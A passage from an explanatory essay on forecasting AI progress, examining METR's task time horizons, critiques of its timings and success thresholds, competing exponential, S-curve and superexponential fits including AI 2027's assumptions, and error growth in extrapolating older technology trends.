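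In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks, which extended the range of task lengths. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, and the reported doubling time is 3.6 months. That is 10% shorter than four months, but choosing a different starting year can more than double the figure, so the difference is weak evidence that progress is speeding up.

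### Is a task ten times as long always as much harder?

METR's curve treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty, whether from 1 minute to 2 or from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve $f$, which can bend but never fall:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

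The number $\alpha_j$ is the ability of system $j$, and $\beta$ and $f$ are the same for all systems. METR had tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each system, and these predicted results no better than a simple logistic curve. Sharing one curve lets every system's results contribute to its shape. A fuller version of Nguyen and Fithian's model also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and accounts for the likelihood that a system that fails a task once will fail it again.

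The researchers found that task difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. A system that can do 2-minute tasks can also do many 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch is probably more than a quirk of the fit, because the researchers' models predicted held-out data better than the logistic curves did. However, the researchers can't explain it in terms of how the systems work, and it might move or disappear with different tasks.

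Between GPT-4 and o1, horizons grew tenfold in 21 months, but nearly all of that growth was in the flat stretch, where longer tasks were scarcely harder. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, they grew 18-fold in 14 months, over a range where each doubling was a real increase in difficulty. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5 hours, the growth was more than sevenfold. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the chart understates how much more ability the later systems gained than the earlier ones. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they consider human time a good guide to difficulty overall.

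### How far the tasks and timings can be trusted

In its March 2026 note METR estimated how much its results depend on choices that could reasonably have gone another way.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the collection includes | Often a factor of 2 either way | |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
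| Leaving out public tasks | Mostly small; 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Usually lower |
| Errors in task lengths | About 30% lower, perhaps 0–60% | About 20% higher, perhaps 0–50% |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important of these. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a system on them. When METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other systems' horizons changed by 5–10%.

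That looks like a sign of leaked answers, and METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found that almost the whole drop came from the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.5 had passed four of the five in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the other in 86% of attempts. The RE-Bench problems all reward optimisation, and Opus 4.6 was generally strong at that, so METR thinks the scores are genuine. If so, skill at one kind of problem added nearly 5 hours to the horizon. A forecaster who treats the 12 hours as a measure of programming in general is relying heavily on a handful of tasks.

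The human timings are weakest for the same long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times, and METR's experts estimated the rest. By comparing estimates with actual timings on other tasks, METR found that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length (and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of 3). These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to be in that group if its estimate is too high. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than METR thinks, and the best systems' horizons are probably shorter too. Capping every task at 8 hours, as a crude correction, lowers recent horizons by 10–15%.

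Witkin's harshest complaint is that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. *weirdml time horizons*, which uses language models to guess how long machine-learning tasks would take people, puts the average experience of METR's contractors at about five years and adds that they could use AI assistance on the RE-Bench problems. AI assistance shortens the human times and so lowers the horizons, and faster engineers would lower them further.

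ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's timings were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another. METR had left out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting these attempts, which show that a task takes at least as long as the person spent on it, raises horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

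If all the timings are off by the same factor, the forecast date shifts by a fixed number of doublings, but the doubling time doesn't change. The misplaced threshold in the worked example has the same effect. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about 5 months at four months per doubling.

The doubling time changes only if the error depends on task length. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, so that an 8-hour task would take a typical engineer 16 hours, while a 1-minute task would still take 1 minute. METR would count 8.9 doublings between those two tasks instead of 9.9. If the error grew steadily in between, a measured doubling time of 4 months would correspond to a true one of 3.6. ErnestScribbler identifies this as the bias that could matter and has asked METR for the data to test it. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related concern that, because most long tasks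 have only estimated times, a consistent error in those estimates could have distorted METR's estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025, when AI systems first reached tasks of that length.

Witkin is right that there are too few timings to estimate horizons precisely, but it doesn't follow that we learn almost nothing from METR's test. The horizons range from seconds to hours, so the growth would be visible even with large errors at any one point. His other complaint, that the tasks are unrealistic, is harder to dismiss because more timings wouldn't fix it.

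METR's main author on these limits concedes part of that point. METR mostly builds tasks that current systems can't do but might manage in one or two years, which could make its tasks more favourable to AI than ordinary work is. OpenAI also found that the price of a programming job on the SWE-Lancer test was unrelated to a system's chance of completing it. Price ought to be a decent guide to the hours a job takes, and the author says he still doesn't know why longer jobs aren't harder for AI there.

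Horizons also vary between fields. Using the same method, METR found horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require looking at a screen, largely because AI systems are poor at visual perception. This is fairly good news for analytical reasoning, because the software trend seems to extend to mathematics, another field with checkable answers, and the worst results come from perception, which is outside the definition of analytical reasoning.

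### Is 50% the right standard?

A system that fails half the time is of little use for work where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR accepts that people would delegate some tasks only to a system that succeeds more than 98% of the time, and rejects the idea that a 50% horizon of some number of hours means people can delegate every shorter task. On METR's older tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly 5 hours but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as earlier systems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Witkin grants that the 50% and 80% horizons have improved at similar rates over the whole series.

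*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR ignores how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR's own alternative curves mostly give longer 80% horizons, up to twice as long. METR has the better evidence here. One of its alternatives takes the average success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length, including hard ones, and makes no assumption about difficulty. Across all of METR's reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon varied by a factor of about 2, so a tenfold overstatement should have shown up. Even if the overstatement were real, it would delay forecasts by only about a year, because a constant factor again doesn't change the doubling time.

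A deeper problem with any fixed success rate is that people fail long tasks too. If a skilled engineer completes 95% of 10-minute tasks but only 40% of 30-hour tasks, a system that completes half of the 30-hour tasks already outperforms the engineer at that length. Some forecasters therefore prefer a human-relative horizon, the task length at which the AI system and people succeed equally often.

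Unfortunately this quantity is extremely unstable. Give people a logistic curve of their own, with 50% point $h_H$ and slope $\beta_H$. The two success rates are equal when $(t/h)^{\beta} = (t/h_H)^{\beta_H}$, which gives

$$t^{*} = \left(\frac{h^{\beta}}{h_H^{\beta_H}}\right)^{1/(\beta - \beta_H)}$$

If the slopes are close together, the exponent is very large. For example, Opus 4.6 has a 50% point of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. If a hypothetical human curve had a 50% point of 10 hours and a slope of 0.5, the exponent would be 10 and the human-relative horizon would be 30 hours. The horizon would rise to 91 hours if the people were slightly weaker, with a 50% point of 8 hours, and fall below 10 hours if they were slightly stronger, with a 50% point of 12.5 hours. If the slopes are equal, the curves never cross, and the system is either better or worse than people at every task length.

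In the discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* (over 800,000 years), the proponent of one such measure accepted that its values depend heavily on the human baseline, but replied that the *date* of human-level performance is steadier, and that a stronger baseline moved it only from early to late 2026. This is plausible because, when AI horizons double every few months, a baseline of people who are twice as capable delays that date by only one doubling time, although the human-relative horizon on any given day may change enormously.

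The proponent's larger point is that progress towards human level is faster than METR's chart suggests, because a fixed 50% success rate becomes a harder standard, relative to people, as tasks get longer. This holds only for tasks and people like those in METR's study. Agents still often fail at real research inside OpenAI, so reaching human level on METR's tasks would be a narrow achievement even if it happened when forecast.

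### An index without a unit

The ECI, which Naam used for his projections, avoids human timings altogether. Nguyen and Fithian explain that Epoch AI, like METR, uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its usual form, the expected score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

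where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. No model has to take every test. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores link the two, and the index can continue after the old test is saturated.

The drawback is that the numbers have no natural unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, since only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every $a_b$ doesn't change them either. Epoch therefore has to choose by convention where zero falls and how large one point is. METR avoids this by tying difficulty to human working time, much as the Lexile Framework, an American scale for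 reading ability, ties its scores to something outside the test.

Without such an anchor, no value of the ECI means "as good as a professional mathematician" unless mathematicians sit the same tests. It's also hard to say whether a gain of 5 points is large. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that claims about exponential or stalled progress need a scale on which one unit always stands for the same improvement, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. According to the essay, no measure of AI capability has this property, and a small rise in a test score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. METR's hours have the same problem. If Nguyen and Fithian are right about the flat stretch, a doubling from 4 minutes to 8 minutes is a much smaller improvement than one from 4 hours to 8 hours.

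Forecasters often convert ECI scores into horizons anyway, at five points per doubling. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to infer that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The five-point rule comes from models that METR measured when it had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so Todd's figure assumes that the rule holds beyond the range where anyone had tested it.

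## Whether progress is steady, accelerating or levelling off

A forecaster who accepts METR's horizons still has to choose a curve to fit to them. Since 2025, researchers have fitted nearly the same data with exponentials, S-curves and curves that reach infinity at a finite date. Most of these curves fit past progress fairly well, but their forecasts of when AI will reach a one-month horizon range from 2027 to never.

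### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Early data from a logistic process look exponential, and the formula shows why they leave the ceiling open. When $t$ is much earlier than the inflection point $t_m$, the exponential term in the denominator of $K/(1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)})$ is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and

$$x(t) \approx Ke^{r(t - t_m)} = \left(Ke^{-rt_m}\right)e^{rt}$$

This is growth at the constant rate $r$. The ceiling $K$ and the inflection date $t_m$ appear only together, inside the bracket. Doubling $K$ and moving $t_m$ one doubling time later leaves the bracket, and so the early curve, unchanged. Early data can therefore determine $r$ and the value of the bracket, but not $K$.

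The gap between the two curves has a simple exact form. If $E$ is the value of the exponential on the right, then

$$x = \frac{E}{1 + E/K}, \qquad \frac{x}{E} = 1 - \frac{x}{K}$$

A logistic curve at 5% of its ceiling is therefore 5% below the exponential, and at the inflection point it is 50% below.

If the exponential trend in horizons has reached 12 hours, a logistic curve with the same early growth would be at 11.3 hours with a ceiling of 200 hours (five working weeks) and at 11.9 hours with a ceiling of 2,000 hours (a working year). METR's interval for its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is far too wide to distinguish these ceilings. Even at the inflection point, the logistic curve is at half the exponential, and METR's choice of tasks often moves a recent horizon by a factor of two. The logistic curve is at a third of the exponential after one more doubling time and at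 a fifth after two. With a doubling time of four months, a levelling-off that was difficult to detect as it began would be hard to miss eight months later.

METR declines to fit a logistic curve partly because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". It also says that the logistic is a poor fit because growth in horizons hasn't slowed. The second reason is weak, because a logistic curve doesn't slow visibly until it nears its ceiling.

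### A forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the ceiling was close. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had considered such a curve in its original paper and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

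Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measured error. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same whether the horizon is short or long. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which gives long horizons much more weight. Suppose a curve predicts 1 minute for a model whose horizon is 6 seconds, and 165 minutes for a model whose horizon is 150 minutes. Measured in squared minutes, the second error counts almost 280 times as much as the first, whereas with logarithms the first counts nearly 600 times as much as the second. The S-curve is therefore in effect a fit to the last few models, whose horizons grew by roughly equal amounts in equal times, as an S-curve does near its middle.

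METR's choice suits these data better. Least squares works best when points are about equally uncertain, and the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its size. An error of 20 minutes is small relative to GPT-5's horizon but many times longer than GPT-2's entire horizon.

The errors that Ge and colleagues report for several curves depend at least as much on the fitting method as on the shape of the curve. If the unit is minutes, the square roots of their mean squared errors give a typical error of about 5 minutes for the simple S-curve and 18 for METR's exponential, though they acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They also fitted a larger exponential model that contains METR's curve as a special case, so it would fit at least as well if both were fitted by the same criterion. Its typical error is 54 minutes because they fitted it to the models' passes and fails on individual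 tasks.

Their more interesting idea is that two technologies lie behind the trend. One is the base language model, which improves with more data and a larger size. The other is reasoning, meaning the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. They multiply the two:

$$h = \gamma_1\,b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\,r(d)\bigr)$$

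Here $h$ is the horizon, $d$ is the release date, and $b$ and $r$ are separate S-curves for base and reasoning ability. For a model without reasoning, $r$ is zero. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

The product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time. While $k$ technologies are all in their early phase, each growing at rate 1, their product grows at rate $k$. The overall rate falls by 1 each time a technology levels off, until growth stops. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for evenly spaced inflection points. On this view, exponential progress continues only as long as researchers keep finding new technologies to multiply by, and we can't tell from the curve whether they will.

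The forecast had a weakness that follows from the logistic formula. It put the reasoning curve's inflection point four months after publication, so that date was estimated from the left side of the S-curve, where data give the least information about the ceiling. At most seven of the 15 models used reasoning.

A logistic curve past its inflection point is above half its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older tasks, so the simple S-curve's ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model isn't among the 15. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon now stands at 12 hours, well above that ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog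 Astral Codex Ten, plots the next model against the predicted curve and puts the forecast first in a list of S-curves called too early.

However, METR had changed its tasks, and the new ones raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about 7 hours, which is above the interval's lower bound for Opus 4.6 (5 hours) but below the one for Claude Mythos Preview (16 hours).

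The two-part curve was no better at predicting the level of time horizons. It was supposed to match METR's trend of doubling every seven months until July 2026. Continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, that trend gives only about 4 hours for July 2026, a level that horizons passed months earlier. METR's original exponential was therefore also too slow for the models of early 2026. A plateau could still come at a much higher level, but there was little sign of one by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months.

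The version that the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted for 2026, *Position*, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract still aims only to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and the failed prediction does not refute that claim. The essay's list of premature S-curves, which also includes forecasts of solar power and birth rates, covers only failures and does not count the plateaus that people predicted correctly.

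### Four curves with the same past

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis that disputed METR's 80% horizons, compared trend shapes more evenly by fitting them all the same way. Like the ECI, it uses item-response theory, but it makes ability a function of release date. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human working time, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The paper compared this line with a quadratic curve and a power law, which both allow the growth rate to rise, and with an S-curve that has a ceiling on ability.

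All four curves were about equally good at predicting results left out of the fit. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets. A horizon of 125 years is one candidate for the level at which AI could take over coding completely.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
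|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Leaving out the S-curve, the average dates for one month are 10 months apart, and the dates for 125 years are 31 months apart. (The one-month dates look late for a 4.3-month doubling time. They make sense if a month means about 730 hours by the clock. For a working month of 167 hours they would be roughly nine months earlier.)

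The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the author's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The intervals are also too narrow because the author treated METR's human times as exact.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author refitted all the curves with the older models included and again found little difference. However, the longer trend has a kink that no single smooth curve follows well.

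### Evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola and including one made of two straight pieces that meet at a kink. It tried them on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML.

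Epoch compared the curves by testing how well each one predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured the prediction error over the following six months, then moved the cutoff forward by one data point and repeated the process. This is a harder test than the one Ge and colleagues used, in which the curve was tested on the same points it was fitted to. A curve that is too flexible can fit past data closely but tends to predict the next six months badly.

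Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on the ECI, the horizons and the mathematics index. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

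The pair of lines, which predicted best, implies that progress sped up once and has been steady since. For horizons, each line represents exponential growth. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well, and Epoch says it can't pin down a growth rate. The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight. Epoch fitted them without the later data, but when it chose which curves to test, it already knew that reasoning models had made a difference. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to add the second line.

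Epoch and the Pennsylvania researchers both split their data to separate reasoning from everything that came before. One analysis projected reasoning progress along a straight line and the other along an S-curve, which levels off, so the two groups reached opposite forecasts.

METR's figures support a speed-up, though the size of the speed-up depends on the tasks used. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019, in a check that excluded the shortest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days on the new tasks and 165 days on the old ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for newer models, which made the trend steeper. The measured doubling time therefore fell by about a fifth without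 any new models. Epoch's result is better supported than METR's alone because the ECI and the mathematics index don't depend on METR's tasks.

Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, so it is weaker evidence about the assessment of arguments.

### AI 2027's shrinking doublings

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made the boldest assumption about acceleration. It estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding the company's best engineer can do, far faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80% horizon, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth (each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before)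 and 10% to growth that slows down. Nikola Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%.

If the first doubling takes time $T$, then $n$ doublings take

$$t_n = T\left(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}\right) = 10T\left(1 - 0.9^n\right)$$

As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero. All the infinitely many doublings together take $10T$, and at that moment the horizon is infinite. Solving for the horizon shows that this is a form of hyperbolic growth:

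$$h(t) = \frac{h_0}{\left(1 - \dfrac{t}{10T}\right)^{6.58}}$$

If the first doubling takes time $T$ and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, growth follows the curve $(1 - t/10T)^{-k}$, where $k = \ln 2/\ln(1/0.9) \approx 6.6$. At first this curve is hard to tell from an exponential with a constant doubling time of $T$. After $2T$ the exponential has grown 4-fold and this curve 4.3-fold. After $4T$ they have grown 16-fold and 29-fold, still less than a factor of two apart. After $8T$ they have grown 256-fold and about 40,000-fold.

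Whether doubling times stay constant or shrink makes more difference to the forecast date for longer tasks. The forecasts here start from METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, count from the start of April 2026, and use METR's three doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days. A working month of 167 hours is $\log_2(167/16) = 3.38$ doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.97 doublings away. With a constant doubling time $T$, reaching them takes $3.38T$ and $6.97T$. If the doublings shrink, starting from $T$, it takes $3.00T$ and $5.20T$.

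| First doubling | Month, constant | Month, shrinking | Year, constant | Year, shrinking | Infinity, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2026 | December 2027 | July 2027 | September 2028 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | April 2027 | September 2028 | February 2028 | November 2029 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | November 2027 | December 2029 | January 2029 | August 2031 |

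All these dates are for a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's. They would be earlier if the true horizon was above 16 hours. For example, a true horizon of 32 hours would make them earlier by one doubling time.

For a time horizon of one working month, the choice of doubling time moves the forecast date by a year, and assuming that the doubling time shrinks moves it by one to two and a half months. For one working year, that assumption moves the date by 5 to 11 months. For 125 working years, with an initial doubling time of 131 days, the forecast is March 2031 if the doubling time stays constant and January 2029 if it shrinks. Someone planning for the next year or two can mostly ignore whether growth is superexponential, but a forecast of fully automated coding depends heavily on it.

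### The dispute over the curve

Critics objected that the starting point hardly matters on such a curve. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 working years, or 20,000 hours. Getting there from 15 minutes requires 16.3 doublings, which take 73 months at a constant rate and 37 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If AI's horizon in March 2025 had been 60 times shorter, at 15 seconds, the wait would be 27 months longer at the constant rate but less than four months longer with the shrinking doubling times. The shrinking-rate forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the initial doubling time and the 10% reduction.

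The critics also complained that the 10% had little support and that the first version of the model treated it as certain. The time until the trend reaches infinity is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the trend reaches infinity after 45 months at 10%, 90 months at 5% and 30 months at 15%. Evidence that doublings are getting shorter isn't enough to choose among these rates.

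Another objection was that even the model's "exponential" option wasn't exponential, because the model added a speed-up from AI systems helping with AI research to every option. The superexponential option therefore accelerated for two reasons. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged a programming error that had exaggerated this research speed-up and moved one median by about nine months.

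Extending the rule of shrinking doubling times backwards from March 2025 gives nine doublings in the previous six years, or one about every eight months on average. METR's original estimate for that period was one every seven months. The curve fits past data fairly well, but so does a constant doubling time, and the two diverge only later.

Lifland revised the model in May 2025. He lowered the starting probability of superexponential growth, made it rise as horizons lengthened, and treated the rate at which doubling times shrink as uncertain. His median for this method moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of that 18-month shift came from better modelling of diminishing returns in software research. The changes to the probability of superexponential growth added about five months, and the uncertainty about its rate added one. According to a later disclaimer, the forecast relies substantially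 on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

After the release of GPT-5, Hilton made a narrower case against the curve in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*. Hilton, a former set theorist who does theoretical research on AI safety, argued that forecasters should give less than 5% confidence to a superexponential fit to the horizons measured so far. He still thinks growth will probably become superexponential eventually, once AI speeds up AI research.

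His main reason is that the recent steepening came from reinforcement learning, which the newest models were the first to use on a large scale. Developers could increase the computing power for it very quickly because they started from so little. Once it costs about as much as the older kinds of training, it can grow only as fast as they do, and the trend should fall back towards its longer-run rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 update, also predicts a slowdown, in 2026 or 2027. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which is the rate reported in November 2026. The slowdown hadn't shown up by then, though a doubling time averaged over several years would be slow to reveal it.

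Hilton also gives a theoretical reason to expect a constant rate. A model learning tasks that are twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice as much computing power to train. If computing power grows exponentially, horizons should too. He advises using the last year's trend to forecast one year ahead and the last five years' trend to forecast five years ahead.

Lifland replied that he mostly agreed about the data, which in his view hardly distinguish the two hypotheses. He argued instead on conceptual grounds that going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks requires new skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, while someone who can already make steady progress on a coding project for a million years needs little more to continue for ten million. Hilton doubted that any such general skill exists. He argued that a project of ten million years might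 be much harder than ten projects of a million years each, because somebody has to combine ten very intricate parts.

Neither has evidence about tasks that long. Lifland's intuition is plausible for extremely long tasks, but the forecast depends on doublings becoming easier as tasks grow from hours to a few years. Nguyen and Fithian found that among METR's longest tasks, each doubling in length still brought a real increase in difficulty.

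A second conceptual argument for superexponential growth is that if a superhuman AI could finish a task of any length, its time horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that this partly assumes its conclusion. If superhuman AI requires superexponential growth, that might equally be a reason to think the present trend won't produce it.

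Hilton answers that no practical system is perfectly reliable. Suppose an AI completes 99% of million-year tasks, and a longer task is several of these in a row. It then completes ten in a row about 90% of the time and 69 in a row half the time, so its 50% horizon is 69 million years. Growing exponentially from 16 hours, the horizon would reach that length in 33 doublings, or about 12 years at 131 days per doubling. Superhuman ability at a finite date therefore doesn't require superexponential growth, unless the ability has to be flawless. Lifland called this kind of reasoning his main reason to doubt an infinite horizon, but he found it strange that an AI at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail once tasks were long enough.

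METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for growth eventually becoming superexponential, but adds that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are highly sensitive to the exact form of that growth, on which there is little data.

### A possible break in mathematics

Hilton has since wondered whether AI's progress in mathematics undermines his argument. He quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who noticed that each year models could solve problems that take people ten times as long. They went from school problems that take five seconds to harder ones that take a minute, then to ten-minute qualifying problems for the American olympiad team, and then to International Mathematical Olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes. From that trend, Brown expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, perhaps in 2028.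 It happened much sooner. Hilton says that a confirmed break in the trend would be substantial evidence against his argument and would change how soon he expects AI to surpass people in other fields.

The case for a break in the trend is still weak. A reader replied that Epoch's mathematics scores showed no clear superexponential growth, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. By the reader's correction of Brown's dates, models reached a success rate of about 83% on one-minute problems in September 2024 and on 100-minute problems in July 2025, a hundredfold increase in problem length in ten months. If a Millennium problem takes a mathematician 10,000 hours, AI would reach it around February 2027 at that faster but constant rate, so a solution around then would imply little acceleration.

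One announced success also doesn't establish a 50% horizon, because AI companies may have tried many open problems and published only the ones they solved. Hilton wants a study that counts failed attempts, accounts for the computing power each attempt used, and estimates how long competent mathematicians would have needed.

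## How fast forecast errors grow and how long trends last

AI's record is too short to show which curve its progress is following, but many older technologies have improved for decades. Researchers have used those histories to measure how wrong an extrapolated trend usually is, and how the error grows as the forecast looks further ahead.

### Forecasts tested on older technologies

The usual test is hindcasting, which means fitting a trend to the data up to a past date and checking it against what came later. Epoch AI used this test to compare its curves. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used it on forecasts of inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, each with 10 to 39 years of yearly data.

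The researchers compared several formulas for how costs fall. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936, they fall by a constant percentage each time the total amount produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was a close second. The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, so each doubling of the total takes about the same time. A formula that combined both laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

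Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws are usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between the two therefore provides little independent confirmation of a forecast.

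Errors also grew more than proportionally with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. They forecast 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error is a factor of 2 for 2020 and about 5 for 2030.

### A random walk with drift

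Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this growth with a simple model. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$. Then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where $\mu$, the drift, is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. The typical size of the shocks, $K$, is the technology's volatility. In an ordinary straight-line fit, a bad year is a temporary departure and costs soon return to the line. In a random walk a bad year does permanent damage, because all later progress starts from the worse level.

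To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest value and adds $\tau$ times the estimated drift. This can go wrong because of new shocks or because the estimate of the drift is off. The new shocks are independent, so their variances add up to $K^2\tau$. The estimated drift is an average of $m$ yearly changes, so it has a variance of $K^2/m$, and multiplying the drift by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. The total is

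$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The next table applies this to a technology with a volatility of 0.24, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for transistor costs. Each number is the factor by which a forecast with a typical error (one standard deviation) would be too high or too low.

| Years ahead | 5-year record | 30-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
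| 10 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
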